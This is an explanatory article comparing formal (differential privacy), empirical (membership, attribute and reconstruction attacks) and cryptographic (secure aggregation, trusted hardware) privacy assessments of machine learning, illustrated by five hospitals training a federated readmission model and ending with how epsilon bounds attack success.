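# Combining formal, empirical and cryptographic privacy assessments of machine learning systems

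## What do formal, empirical and cryptographic assessments each measure?

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer tunes until the function fits a set of examples. When the examples are medical records, messages or purchases, both the finished model and the data that computers exchange during tuning can contain traces of them. Researchers assess this risk in three ways, which come from separate fields. Theorists prove limits on what a published result can reveal about any one person. Security researchers attack models and count how often they succeed. Cryptographers and chip designers develop ways to keep data hidden while a computer processes it.

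A formal assessment produces a number from a proof, an empirical assessment produces a success rate from an experiment, and a cryptographic assessment produces a guarantee that holds under certain assumptions. People whose data go into a system would rather have one answer about the whole system. Whether such an answer is possible depends on what each assessment measures, which is easiest to see by following a single record.

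### One patient's record

Suppose five hospitals want to predict which heart-failure patients will be readmitted within thirty days. Each has 20,000 patient records, and none may share them, so they use federated learning. A coordinating server sends the current model to every hospital, each hospital uses its own records to work out how the model should change, and the server adds up the changes to update the model. This repeats for many rounds.

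The five hospitals promise their patients two protections. They use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals to the server only the total of the hospitals' changes. They also claim record-level differential privacy with ε = 2 and δ = 10^-6, which mathematically limits what can be learned from the result. After training, doctors elsewhere can enter a patient's details into a query interface and get a predicted risk.

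Ana is a patient at one of the five.

| Stage | What exists of Ana's record | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Local storage | The full record | Staff at her hospital, and anyone who breaks into its computers |
| Gradient | Numbers that describe how her record would change the model | Her hospital; also the server's operator, if updates travel unprotected |
| Aggregation | One contribution to a noisy total | The server's operator, and any hospital that compares successive models |
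| Trained model | A slight influence on the parameters | All five hospitals and the server's operator |
| Query answers | A slight influence on predicted risks | Any doctor with access to the interface |

A gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, giving the direction in which to adjust the model so that it fits an example better. Ana's record never leaves her hospital, but an update computed from her gradient does. *DisAgg* (2026), a proposal for more efficient secure aggregation, notes that even a server operator who follows the protocol can inspect each unprotected update and may infer sensitive facts from it. Alkharsh, Abadi and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 29 systems in which a data owner hands part of the training to another machine. In one of their own experiments, run on Raspberry Pi computers, the data owner kept the labels (the correct answers for the examples)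 to itself, but the team could still infer them from the gradients.

The query interface also exposes the details of a new patient, which the doctor types in. The hospitals' ε covers only training records, so it gives this patient no privacy guarantee.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, or DP, is a property of a procedure. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains Ana's record, and run the same randomised procedure M on each. In the definition that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use, M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

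Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The limit applies in both directions because D and D′ are interchangeable. With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4. If training without Ana's record would produce a certain kind of model with probability 1 percent, training with the record would produce that kind with probability at most about 7.4 percent. Working out how much an attacker can learn from such a factor takes a separate calculation.

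The δ is a small allowance for cases in which the limit on the ratio does not hold. Abadi and colleagues prefer a δ below one divided by the number of records. This is sensible because a procedure that published each record with probability δ would satisfy the definition, even with ε = 0. On the hospitals' 100,000 records, such a procedure would expose an average of a tenth of a record with δ = 10^-6 and ten patients' records with δ = 10^-4.

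The guarantee also depends on the privacy unit, which is what counts as one unit of data. Abadi and colleagues compare datasets that differ in a single training example. Wagh, Machanavajjhala and colleagues (2020), in *DP-Cryptography*, compare datasets that differ in everything one user contributed. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), on banks and hospitals, uses the whole institution as the unit. The same ε and δ therefore guarantee very different things in these papers. If Ana was admitted three times and has three records, a record-level ε of 2 becomes an ε of 6 for her as a person, the factor of 7.4 becomes about 400, and δ grows too.

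In return, the guarantee holds whatever the attacker already knows. Abadi and colleagues allow for an attacker who knows the training method, has the model's parameters and controls every other record in the dataset. The guarantee also holds after any later processing of the output, so the limit that applies to the model also applies to answers from the query interface.

The usual way to train a neural network with this property is DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues described. It limits each record's influence during training. Adding noise to the finished parameters would be simpler, but in general there is no tight estimate of how much those parameters depend on one record, and noise sized for the worst case would ruin the model. At each step of DP-SGD, the program draws a random batch of records and then does the following:

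1. Clip: it computes a gradient g for each record and shrinks it to g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), so that no gradient is longer than a chosen length C.
2. Sum: it adds up the clipped gradients. One record can now shift the total by at most C.
3. Add noise: it adds to each coordinate of the total a random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC.

It divides the noisy total by the batch size, adjusts the parameters and repeats the process. With σ = 4, the typical noise in each coordinate is four times the most any single record could contribute, but a trend shared by a thousand records can still be detected. In the hospital example, each of the five hospitals clips its own records' gradients, sums them and adds noise with a fifth of the required variance, so that the combined total has the full variance. A single hospital's update has less noise than the privacy claim requires, which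 is one reason to prevent the server from seeing the five updates separately.

Each training step loses some privacy, and a bookkeeping method called a privacy accountant adds up the losses. For a run of 10,000 steps with σ = 4, batches of 1 percent of the data and δ = 10^-5, Abadi and colleagues calculated ε ≈ 9.34 using the best general theorem then available and ε ≈ 1.26 using their new accountant. The training, noise and resulting model were the same, so the lower ε came entirely from a better proof.

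### Attacks

The empirical tradition starts from the attacker. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, catalogues the main attacks on training data.

Membership inference tries to tell whether Ana's record was in the training data. In a simple version, the attacker guesses that it was if the model's error on her record is below some threshold, because models tend to fit their training examples better than other examples. Everyone in this training set has heart failure, so learning that Ana's record was in it reveals her diagnosis. De Cristofaro (2020), in *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning*, makes the same point about health records in general and adds that membership inference often leads to further attacks.

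In attribute inference, an attacker who already knows some facts about a person uses the model to infer another. For example, someone who knows Ana's age and admission dates might infer whether she drinks. Reconstruction goes further and recovers whole records from a model or from published statistics. Wagh and colleagues report that an internal team at the US Census Bureau tried this on the Bureau's own 2010 tables. The team correctly rebuilt the address block, age, gender, race and ethnicity of 142 million people, 46 percent of the population, and then used commercial data to attach names to 52 million of them.

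Property inference tries to learn a fact about the whole dataset, such as the share of a hospital's patients who are uninsured. NIST explains that DP by definition limits membership inference and reconstruction, but several teams that used it against property inference reported negative results. These results don't contradict the mathematics of DP, because limiting the influence of one record leaves a fact about thousands of records largely unchanged.

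What an attacker can learn also depends on access. Outside doctors see only predicted risks, whereas each of the five hospitals holds the model's parameters. De Cristofaro calls a hospital that only studies what it receives a passive attacker, and one that alters its part of the training to learn more about the others an active attacker. Tests against passive attackers are poor evidence of what an active attacker could learn.

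### Cryptography and trusted hardware

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. The field began with a puzzle Andrew Yao posed in 1982, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. *Distributed Security* (2026) gives the modern definition, which compares the real protocol with an ideal one that gives each party only its result. The protocol is secure if a program called a simulator, given only the dishonest parties' own inputs and outputs, can produce a record of the exchange that no efficient test can distinguish from the real one. This means the dishonest parties learn nothing from the exchange that they could not have worked out from their own inputs and outputs.

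Secure aggregation is MPC for one function, the sum. In a common design, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose two hospitals hold the values 5 and 7, agree on 40, and count modulo 100, so that 100 wraps round to 0. The first sends 5 + 40 = 45, and the second sends 7 − 40 + 100 = 67. Either number alone looks random, but they add up to 112, which wraps round to 12, the correct total. Real systems do this for every parameter with a far larger modulus, typically 2^32 or more according to *DisAgg*.

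These guarantees assume that the attacker lacks the computing power to solve certain mathematical problems (computational hardness) and that collusion is limited. *Federated Generation of Synthetic RNA-seq Data* (2026), for example, divides a computation on genetic data among three servers, and its guarantee holds if one server is corrupt but not if two collude. Many protocols also assume that participants are curious but follow the rules, and Wagh and colleagues note that protecting against participants who cheat requires extra computation.

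Even a perfect protocol reveals its output. If four of the five hospitals pool their updates, they can subtract them from the total to get the fifth hospital's update. This doesn't break the cryptography, because the hospitals already know their own updates and the protocol is meant to give them the total.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) instead runs the computation in an area that the processor isolates from the machine's own operator. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes a design by the chip maker AMD in which the processor encrypts a program's memory with a key that the cloud operator's software never holds, and detects tampering. Through remote attestation, the processor also signs a report of which code it loaded, so the hospitals could check what the server was running before they sent it anything.

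Users of such a chip have fewer parties to trust, but they still rely on AMD's manufacturing, keys and firmware, on whoever physically controls the machine to behave well, and on their own code. Attestation identifies the code but does not show that it is correct; Asad and colleagues observe that the chip would sign an accurate report of a program containing a back door. The design's guarantees do not cover side channels, such as the timing of a program's operations, and researchers have broken some TEEs in practice.

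### The computation and its result

Wagh and colleagues distinguish secure computation, which ensures that the parties learn only the output, from DP, which limits what the output reveals about individuals. Neither can replace the other.

If the hospitals run secure aggregation flawlessly but add no noise, the server's operator never sees a single hospital's update, yet the finished model may have memorised Ana's record, and secure aggregation would not remove it. MPC does not restrict which function the parties compute, so a protocol for the function "output Ana's record" could fully meet its security definition.

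In the reverse case, the hospitals send their raw records to the server, whose operator trains the model with DP-SGD and publishes it. The published model satisfies ε = 2, but the operator can read every file. In the draft *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Near and Darais (2023) warned that DP protects data in intentional releases but not during collection, storage and analysis, and that a breach of the raw data completely nullifies the guarantee. NIST replaced the draft with a final version in March 2025.

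Local DP can protect people's data from the server by itself, because each person adds noise before sending anything. Google, Apple and Microsoft have all used it, but it is less accurate than having a trusted collector add noise once. Wagh and colleagues estimate that, in a database of a billion people, local DP would miss any trait shared by fewer than about 30,000 people, while a trusted collector could detect traits shared by about 100. Much of the appeal of combining DP with cryptography is getting close to the trusted collector's accuracy without having to trust a collector.

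### What kind of evidence each one gives

A DP proof gives an upper bound on leakage. It covers every attack, including those not yet invented, but it applies to the procedure as specified and can lie far above the true leakage. Abadi and colleagues reduced ε from 9.34 to 1.26 by finding a better proof about the same training run, so the actual leakage did not change. When ε is large, the bound is uninformative. NIST gives ε = 19.61 for the 2020 US census, which would allow output probabilities to differ by a factor of roughly 330 million, so any confidence in the census's privacy has to come from something other than the bound.

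An empirical assessment attacks the system and observes whether it leaks. If a tester can reliably identify members of the hospitals' training set, the system leaks, whatever has been proved about it. A failed attack is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that one method, with one level of access and effort, did not work. NIST recommends attack-based audits as a complement to the theory, but some projects rely on experiments alone. The *FPLIER* paper (2026) notes that strong DP noise can spoil results on biomedical data. Its federated system instead relies on secure aggregation and on tests that identify settings that appear safe. This choice is defensible, but it gives patients no guaranteed limit on what a better attack might find.

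A cryptographic guarantee has no adjustable parameter like ε. Leakage beyond the output is negligible while the guarantee's assumptions hold, but it can be total if one of them fails. For example, if the server's operator has already read a hospital's update, a small ε on the final model does not protect that hospital's patients from what the update revealed.

### Security posture

*Security posture*, as defined in NIST's computer security glossary, is broader than any of these assessments. It covers the security status of an organisation's networks, information and systems, based on resources such as people, hardware, software and policies, and on the capabilities to manage the defence and "to react as the situation changes". A proof, an attack score and an attestation report each describe a system at one moment. Security posture also includes the people who must act when those descriptions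 are no longer accurate.

For the hospitals, a combined assessment would have to state, for each observer (the server's operator, a fellow hospital, an outside doctor), everything that observer can see over the life of the system, what limits it, and the evidence and assumptions behind those limits. Existing designs often do less. In the systems that Alkharsh and colleagues reviewed, privacy mechanisms protected selected pieces of data without necessarily accounting for everything an observer accumulates. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes a more complete arrangement. Devices encrypt their data so that only approved code inside TEEs can decrypt it, DP algorithms produce the output, and a public log lets outsiders inspect which code is approved. Side channels remain an acknowledged limitation.

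Reacting to change is easy to neglect, even when every component works. Suppose the hospitals retrain next year on the same records with the same settings. Each of the two models satisfies ε = 2 and δ = 10^-6, but for an observer who has both, the basic rule for adding up DP guarantees gives ε = 4 and δ = 2 × 10^-6. Both proofs are still correct, so unless someone at the hospitals tracks the total, the consortium will keep telling Ana that her ε is 2.

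## How does a threat model state what is being assessed?

Suppose two testers examine the hospitals' model. One queries the interface about typical patients, cannot tell members of the training set from anyone else, and reports that the model is private. The other has the model's parameters, can nearly always tell that the most unusual patient in the data was a member, and reports that the model leaks. Both are right about the level of access and the patients they tested.

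A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and allies. The claim that a model is private can be tested only if these are specified. *Evaluating Privacy in Machine Learning* (Paverd, 2023) lists what a threat model must settle: which attacks matter, where the training data come from, who picks the target record, what the attacker can observe and how to score success.

### The membership game

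Cryptographers settle such questions by writing a game, a short experiment with exact rules. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!*, collected the games that researchers had defined for machine learning and rewrote them in a common form. A challenger plays the part of the system, and an attacker tries to guess a secret. The membership inference game goes as follows:

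1. The challenger draws a set S of n − 1 records from a population.
2. The challenger draws two more records, z₀ and z₁, from the same population.
3. The challenger flips a fair coin to get b, which is 0 or 1.
4. The challenger trains a model on S and z_b.
5. The attacker receives the model, z₀, and a description of the training method and the population, and guesses b.

Guessing b means guessing whether z₀ was in the training data. The attacker's score, called the advantage, is 2 × Pr[correct guess] − 1, which equals the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. An attacker who guesses by tossing a coin scores 0, and one who is right 60 percent of the time scores 0.2.

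When the secret is not one of two equally likely values, the score is measured against a different baseline. This baseline, G, is the success rate of an attacker who never sees the model, and the advantage is (Pr[correct] − G) / (1 − G). For example, if 90 percent of patients are non-smokers, anyone can be right 90 percent of the time by always answering "non-smoker". An attack that is right 95 percent of the time therefore has an advantage of (0.95 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0.5.

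A small change to the rules can make a tester report a leak that has nothing to do with the model. Suppose the tester draws non-members only from outside the training set, and half of all draws from the population give the same common record. That record is almost certainly in the training set, so it almost never appears as a non-member. Salem and colleagues point out that an attacker could ignore the model, answer "member" whenever the common record comes up, and have an advantage of about one half.

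### Changing the rules

Other attacks come from editing individual steps.

| Game | What changes | What the attacker must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | Step 5: the attacker gets z₀ with a field missing | The missing field |
| Reconstruction | Steps 2 and 3: there is one target record and no coin. Step 5: the attacker gets S instead of z₀ | The target record, or something close to it |
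| DP distinguishing | Steps 1 and 2: the attacker chooses S, z₀ and z₁ | b |
| Property inference | Step 1: the coin decides which of two populations the training data come from | Which population it was |

The attribute inference game keeps the coin because the attacker's advantage is their success when z₀ was in the training data minus their success when it was not. Suppose the model has learned that patients with Ana's pattern of admissions usually drink. An attacker can use this to guess that Ana drinks, but the guess works equally well whether or not she was in the data, so the advantage is zero. People disagree about whether such an inference violates anyone's privacy, and those who think it does need a different game to measure it.

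The DP distinguishing game restates the definition of differential privacy with an explicit attacker, who knows everything except which of two records the challenger used. Salem and colleagues define the game as swapping one record for another. The hospitals' ε of 2 applies to adding or removing one record. A swap is one removal plus one addition, so the hospitals' claim guarantees only ε = 4 in this game.

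Who picks the target matters as much as the attacker's goal. Picking the target at random measures the average risk, naming Ana as the target measures her risk, and letting the attacker choose measures the worst case. An attack that does no better than guessing on average may still succeed against particular people. The game also specifies the attacker's access. If the attacker has only the query interface, the challenger answers queries in step 5 instead of providing the model, and can stop after a set number.

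### Which results carry over

Testing every game would take a lot of work. Testers can avoid some of this work with a reduction, which converts any attack on game B into an attack on game A that keeps at least a fraction c of the original attack's advantage. If no attack on A has an advantage above p, then no attack on B has an advantage above p/c.

A limit on membership inference also limits attribute inference, with c = 1. To find out whether Ana was in the data, a tester can hide her drinking status, have an attribute attack guess it, and answer "member" if the guess is correct. This membership attack has the same advantage as the attribute attack. In the other direction, c is 1/m, where m is the number of values the hidden field can take, so a limit on attribute inference gives only a weak limit on membership inference when the field has more than two possible values.

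A limit on DP distinguishing extends to the most other attacks. The same limit applies to membership inference, because an attacker who may choose the records can choose them at random. It also limits reconstruction. If an attacker could reconstruct the target 90 percent of the time, and records drawn at random were almost never close to each other, the corresponding DP distinguishing attack would have an advantage of about 0.8.

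Some proved implications are too weak to use. A limit on reconstruction also limits membership inference, but the guaranteed reconstruction advantage is only c times the membership advantage, where c is one divided by the number of possible records. With twenty yes-or-no fields there are about a million possible records, so a membership advantage of 0.5 guarantees a reconstruction advantage of only about 0.0000005. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) gives another way to turn membership inference into reconstruction, for any learning algorithm. The attacker runs a membership test on a set of candidate records, and the test has to be accurate enough on a particular, difficult distribution of data.

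Other implications fail, and one example shows this for several of them. Let each record be a 0 or a 1, and let the "model" be the sum of all the records. An attacker who knows only the population has a membership advantage of at most 1/√n, or about 0.003 for 100,000 patients. An attacker who knows all the other records can subtract them from the sum and get the last one exactly. Resistance to the membership game therefore doesn't imply resistance to reconstruction or DP distinguishing, because the attacker in both games knows more. Property inference has no connection with any other game in either direction, which is consistent with the negative results NIST reported for DP.

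For the hospitals, a proved DP bound therefore covers membership inference, attribute inference and reconstruction, while a failed membership attack on randomly chosen patients gives little evidence about other attacks or other patients.

### Games and the cryptographic definition

Paverd compares the membership game with a standard encryption game, in which the attacker picks two messages, the challenger encrypts one, and the attacker guesses which. Replacing the messages with records and encryption with training gives nearly the DP distinguishing game, which is scored the same way.

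An encryption scheme fails if any efficient attacker has more than a negligible advantage. Training cannot meet that standard, because if swapping any one record had a negligible effect on the model, swapping all 100,000 in turn would also have a negligible effect, and the model would have learned nothing. Researchers therefore report how large the advantage is instead. Unlike most encryption games, most privacy games also put no limit on the attacker's computing power.

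The definition of secure multiparty computation compares a real protocol with an ideal one. It resembles a game in that an attacker with stated powers must be unable to tell the two apart. But it covers any goal the attacker might have, including goals nobody has thought of, rather than singling one out, because whatever the server's operator could learn from the real protocol, the operator could also have learned from the ideal one.

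However, the cryptographic definition does not limit what the result itself reveals, so it and privacy games suit different parts of the problem. The cryptographic definition justifies treating the operator as someone who sees only totals, and a privacy game measures what those totals reveal. Showing that the two guarantees hold together requires a further proof. Salem and colleagues caution that their games run sequentially and do not directly fit federated learning, in which many parties act at once.

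### Finding the threats

A game tests a threat that someone has already thought of. To find threats, engineers usually draw a data-flow diagram, which shows the people and outside organisations, the programs, the databases, the flows between them, and the boundaries where data pass from one party's control to another's. They then go through each part of the diagram with a checklist.

STRIDE is a checklist of security threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. LINDDUN is its counterpart for privacy: linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and unintervenability, and non-compliance. The two lists conflict on repudiation, because STRIDE treats users' ability to deny their actions as a threat, while LINDDUN treats the lack of that ability as one.

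Each LINDDUN threat type has a tree of more specific threats. *The Right Tool for the Job* (2026) explains that the lower branches describe more exactly how and why a threat arises. If an analyst examines the flow of updates from Ana's hospital to the server and reaches "detecting", which means working out that someone is involved, the threat is membership inference and the analyst can write down the game.

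In *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (Liao, Bellemans and colleagues, 2026), three researchers applied LINDDUN to a chatbot that answers employees' questions about holidays and company policy. They found 127 threats, including that logs of voice recordings could prevent employees from plausibly denying that they asked a sensitive question. Many of the risks fitted LINDDUN's existing categories, but the team concluded that LINDDUN needs "substantial extensions" where parties share intermediate computations, as in federated learning. Their reason, which also applies to the hospitals' gradients, is that numbers that look harmless can identify someone after analysis.

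In *PriMod4AI*, Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues (2026) supplement LINDDUN with a catalogue of attacks on trained models, drawn from about 30 publications. For each flow in a diagram, their program retrieves the seven most relevant passages from the two sources and gives them to a language model, which returns a list of threats with reasons. They tried two language models on a face-recognition login and a self-driving car.

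Since no expert-checked list of the threats in these systems exists, the team could measure agreement but not accuracy. PriMod4AI found 77.5 to 85.2 percent of the pairs of flow and threat type that PILLAR, an earlier tool that automates LINDDUN, had found. The two language models agreed on 78 percent of threats for the login and 71.5 percent for the car, after the team merged threat names that shared as little as a fifth of their words. The team also reports Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, as 0.75 and 0.69. These values cannot be right as defined, because κ can be at most about 0.58 for yes-or-no judgements with 78 percent raw agreement.

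The catalogue widens the search. For the car, one language model identified 11 kinds of attack on trained models and the other identified 7, none of which PILLAR is built to find. But these attacks fit poorly into a method that examines one flow at a time, because Ana's influence on the parameters goes wherever the model goes. Savaliya and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks do not belong to any particular flow.

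### Attackers who work together

Analysts usually consider one attacker at a time. In *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines*, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) studied how one attacker's results can help another. They collected 28 papers in which tampering with the training data makes a later attack easier, and 12 in which one attack on a finished model supplies what another needs, such as realistic data or a working copy of the model. They derived the rule of thumb that collusion is likely to help if the first attack provides something the second depends on.

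They tested the rule on five combinations that nobody had tried. In one, the attacker had to tell whether 45 or 55 percent of the people in a set of celebrity photographs belonged to a given group. The attack was right 70 percent of the time with models trained independently for comparison, and 98 to 99 percent of the time with copies of the target model that an ally had extracted through queries. Training records that an ally had reconstructed from gradients also helped, raising accuracy from 63 to 88 percent in one property inference test. In membership inference, at a false positive rate of 1 percent, they raised the true positive rate only from 1.5 to 3.5 percent on one dataset and from 2.5 to 2.8 percent on another. This gain shrank when the attacker used too many imperfect reconstructions.

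The fifth prediction was that poisoning the training data would not help someone copy the model. The copies got worse, but this is a weak test because poisoning also cut the target model's accuracy, from 62 to 34 percent on one dataset. Duddu and colleagues describe their rule as a heuristic based on correlations. Five cases are too few to show how often it fails, but they do show that testing two attackers separately can understate what they can do together.

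### Four observers of the hospitals' system

Applied to the hospitals, the method gives each observer a different game.

| Observer | What the observer sees | Goal | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server's operator | The noisy total from every round, and every version of the model | Learn whether Ana is in the data | Membership inference, with Ana as the fixed target |
| Another hospital | Every version of the model, and its own updates | Learn what share of patients at Ana's hospital are uninsured | Property inference |
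| Outside doctor | Predicted risks, up to a query limit | Learn whether Ana drinks | Attribute inference through queries |
| Company that hosts the query interface | The details that doctors type in | Learn who the new patients are | A coin decides which of two patients a doctor asks about, and the company guesses |

The hospitals' ε of 2 limits what the operator and the doctor can learn about Ana, but it does not cover facts about thousands of patients or the details of new patients.

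Attackers can also learn more by working together. If four hospitals pool what they know, they can subtract from the total both their own updates and the noise they added, which makes up four fifths of the noise variance. The remaining noise hiding Ana's record then has a standard deviation about 2.2 times smaller than the privacy claim assumes, so the claim of ε = 2 no longer holds against this coalition. The operator could also give the model's parameters to the doctor, who would no longer need the query interface.

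### Channels that nobody listed

All of these methods start from a list of what the attacker can see. In the membership game, that list is step 5. If the training time also depends on the data, an attacker who can measure it has information that the game leaves out. Duddu and colleagues also exclude side channels from their survey, and PriMod4AI examines only the flows an engineer has drawn.

*Toward Realistic Privacy Risk in FL-Enabled OT Intrusion Detection Systems* (Imperatrice and Romano, 2026) identifies such a gap in industrial networks. Engineers there commonly plan security around the Purdue model, a layered map of factory equipment, control systems and office computers. The map doesn't show the updates that sites exchange in federated learning. A firewall can detect that an update has passed but not what it reveals, so nobody assesses what the aggregation server could infer. Imperatrice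 and Romano propose a separate view that shows these exchanges across the map's layers. They are building a simulated power grid to measure how much information the updates leak.

A register of privacy claims can show a reviewer which channels the hospitals considered, but it won't list any they forgot. Suppose the training software at Ana's hospital sends its manufacturer crash reports that contain fragments of memory. None of the four games includes the manufacturer, so the hospitals could pass every test even if one of those reports had left a copy of Ana's record in a support mailbox.

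## What attack success does a formal guarantee allow?

The hospitals can prove that ε = 2, but Ana may ask how likely an attacker is to find her in the data. A short calculation converts ε into an answer, because the definition of differential privacy limits how well membership attacks can work.

### From ε to a success rate

Suppose an attacker has the finished model and must choose between two hypotheses. Either the hospitals trained on dataset D, which contains Ana's record, or they trained on D′, which is identical except that her record is missing. Whatever method the attacker uses, some set S of possible models leads them to answer "member". If Ana is in the data, they are right whenever the model falls in S, so their true positive rate (TPR) is Pr[M(D) ∈ S]. If she isn't, they are wrong whenever it falls in S, so their false positive rate (FPR) is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. Substituting both into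 the definition gives

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

*On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) uses this inequality and its mirror image as the definition of differential privacy. With ε = 2, an attacker with an FPR of 1 percent has a TPR of at most about 7.4 percent. The hospitals' δ of 10^-6 adds only 0.0001 percentage points to this limit.

Applying the definition to the models that lead the attacker to answer "non-member" gives another limit, which matters at high false positive rates:

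TPR ≤ 1 − e^−ε × (1 − δ − FPR)

The guarantee also limits how much an attacker can trust a "member" answer. If Ana was equally likely to be in or out of the data beforehand, the odds that the answer is right are TPR to FPR. When δ is negligible, those odds are at most e^ε to 1, or 7.4 to 1 for the hospitals, so a "member" answer is right at most 88 percent of the time. If the attacker initially thought Ana had a 1 percent chance of being in the data, the answer could raise that to at most about 7 percent.

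With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981. At an FPR of 1 percent, the first inequality allows a TPR of 2,981 percent, which is no limit, and the second allows 99.97 percent. The first inequality limits the TPR only when the FPR is below about 0.03 percent. It allows a TPR of 30 percent at an FPR of 0.01 percent, and 3 percent at an FPR of 0.001 percent.

Very low FPRs matter when an attacker searches a long list. An attacker who checks the 100,000 patients and a million other people at an FPR of 0.001 percent would wrongly flag about ten people and correctly flag at most about 3,000 patients. So ε = 8 prevents this attacker from finding more than about 3 percent of the patients, but allows them to be nearly certain about those they find.

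### A curve instead of a pair

These limits are pessimistic for most real training runs. A procedure that reports whether Ana is in the data, and is right 99.97 percent of the time and wrong otherwise, satisfies ε = 8. Any limit derived from ε = 8 alone therefore has to allow for it. DP-SGD, which adds normally distributed noise at every step, reveals membership much less clearly.

A privacy accountant can prove many (ε, δ) pairs for one training run, with a smaller δ for each larger ε. Each pair sets two straight-line limits on an attacker's TPR, and all of these limits apply at once. Together they form a curve that can lie far below the limits from any single pair.

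*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) proposed f-differential privacy (f-DP), in which the guarantee is a whole curve, the trade-off function f. An attack with an FPR of α must miss at least a fraction f(α) of members, so TPR ≤ 1 − f(FPR). *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) explains that (ε, δ)-DP is a special case in which f is made up of straight line segments.

For DP-SGD, a single number μ often describes the curve almost perfectly. Under μ-Gaussian DP, a membership attack is at least as hard as looking at one random number and deciding whether it came from a normal distribution centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with standard deviation 1. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, this means

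TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ)

*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) gives μ = 0.45 for a Gaussian curve with ε = 2 and μ = 1.53 for one with ε = 8, both at δ = 10^-6. The table compares the highest TPR that each kind of guarantee allows.

| FPR | ε = 2, single pair | ε = 2, Gaussian curve | ε = 8, single pair | ε = 8, Gaussian curve |
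|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 20% | 99.97% | 60% |
| 1% | 7.4% | 3.0% | 99.97% | 21% |
| 0.01% | 0.074% | 0.054% | 30% | 1.4% |
| 0.001% | 0.0075% | 0.007% | 3.0% | 0.3% |

If Ana is equally likely to be in or out and the attacker must answer every time, the curve lowers the highest accuracy the attacker can reach from 88 to 59 percent for ε = 2, and from 99.97 to 78 percent for ε = 8. An attacker who rarely answers "member" can be more reliable when they do. At a TPR of one in 100,000, those answers can be right about 89 percent of the time under the hospitals' curve. This is slightly above the earlier 88 percent because a δ of 10^-6 is not negligible at such a low rate.

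Gomez and colleagues found the same gap for a real image classifier trained with DP-SGD to ε = 8 and δ = 10^-5. At an FPR of 10 percent, the curve limits TPR to 61 percent, whereas the single (ε, δ) pair allows more than 99.9 percent. Such curves probably overstate the achievable attack success only slightly, since attacks on training sets designed for testing come close to the limits that privacy accountants compute.

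The hospitals can use the Gaussian columns only if their accountant has computed the curve for their actual training run, because a published (ε, δ) pair doesn't imply any value of μ. For example, a procedure that releases the entire dataset with probability 10^-6 satisfies the hospitals' pair, but no finite μ covers it, because a release leaves the attacker certain. For DP-SGD with σ of at least 2 and at least 400 steps, Gomez and colleagues' rule of thumb is that reporting μ instead of the full curve overstates the attacker's greatest possible advantage by at most 2 percentage points. Some other methods fit a Gaussian curve badly, and for those they recommend publishing the tightest guarantee available, such as the full curve.

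A single number also makes systems easier to compare. A Gaussian procedure with ε = 8 at δ = 10^-9 is more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10^-5, although its ε is larger. Comparing μ ranks them correctly, since the first has μ = 1.26 and the second has μ = 1.31.

### One formula for three attacks

Ana may worry less about membership than about what an attacker could learn from her record. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, showed that the same curve limits all three attacks in the title:

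success ≤ 1 − f(baseline)

Their attacker knows every record except Ana's, and knows how likely each possible version of hers is. The baseline is again the best success rate without seeing the model, and it depends on the goal:

- **Attribute inference:** the probability of the most common value. If 70 percent of patients like Ana don't drink, the baseline is 70 percent.
- **Reconstruction:** the probability that the best single guess is close enough to the true record. *Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which m candidates are equally likely and the baseline is 1/m.
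- **Re-identification:** the probability that a description of a given rarity fits the unknown record by chance. Kulynych and colleagues count the attack as a success if the description fits that record and nobody else's. They acknowledge that singling someone out in this way is necessary for re-identification but not sufficient.

The proof reuses the membership argument. For any version of Ana's record, the models on which the attack succeeds form a set, like S above. If the hospitals had trained without her record, the attacker could not have used the model to help guess which version was hers, so the average success rate would be no higher than the baseline. The trade-off function limits how much adding her record can raise the chance of success. Averaging over all the versions preserves the inequality because 1 − f is concave, so it flattens out as the baseline rises. Kulynych and Asoodeh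 (2026), in *Integral Probability Boundaries*, later derived the result in a few lines from a more general inequality and describe these bounds as empirically the tightest known in many settings.

The table above therefore also covers these attacks, with "baseline" in place of FPR. If an attacker has narrowed Ana's record down to ten equally likely candidates, the hospitals' model can raise the attacker's chance of picking the right one from 10 to at most 20 percent. The chance of guessing correctly about her drinking can rise from 70 to at most about 84 percent. Kulynych and colleagues also prove a stricter limit for yes-or-no facts. It requires a guarantee for swapping one version of a record for another, which doubles the hospitals' μ to 0.9. Even with the larger μ, this limit for Ana's drinking is only about 74 percent.

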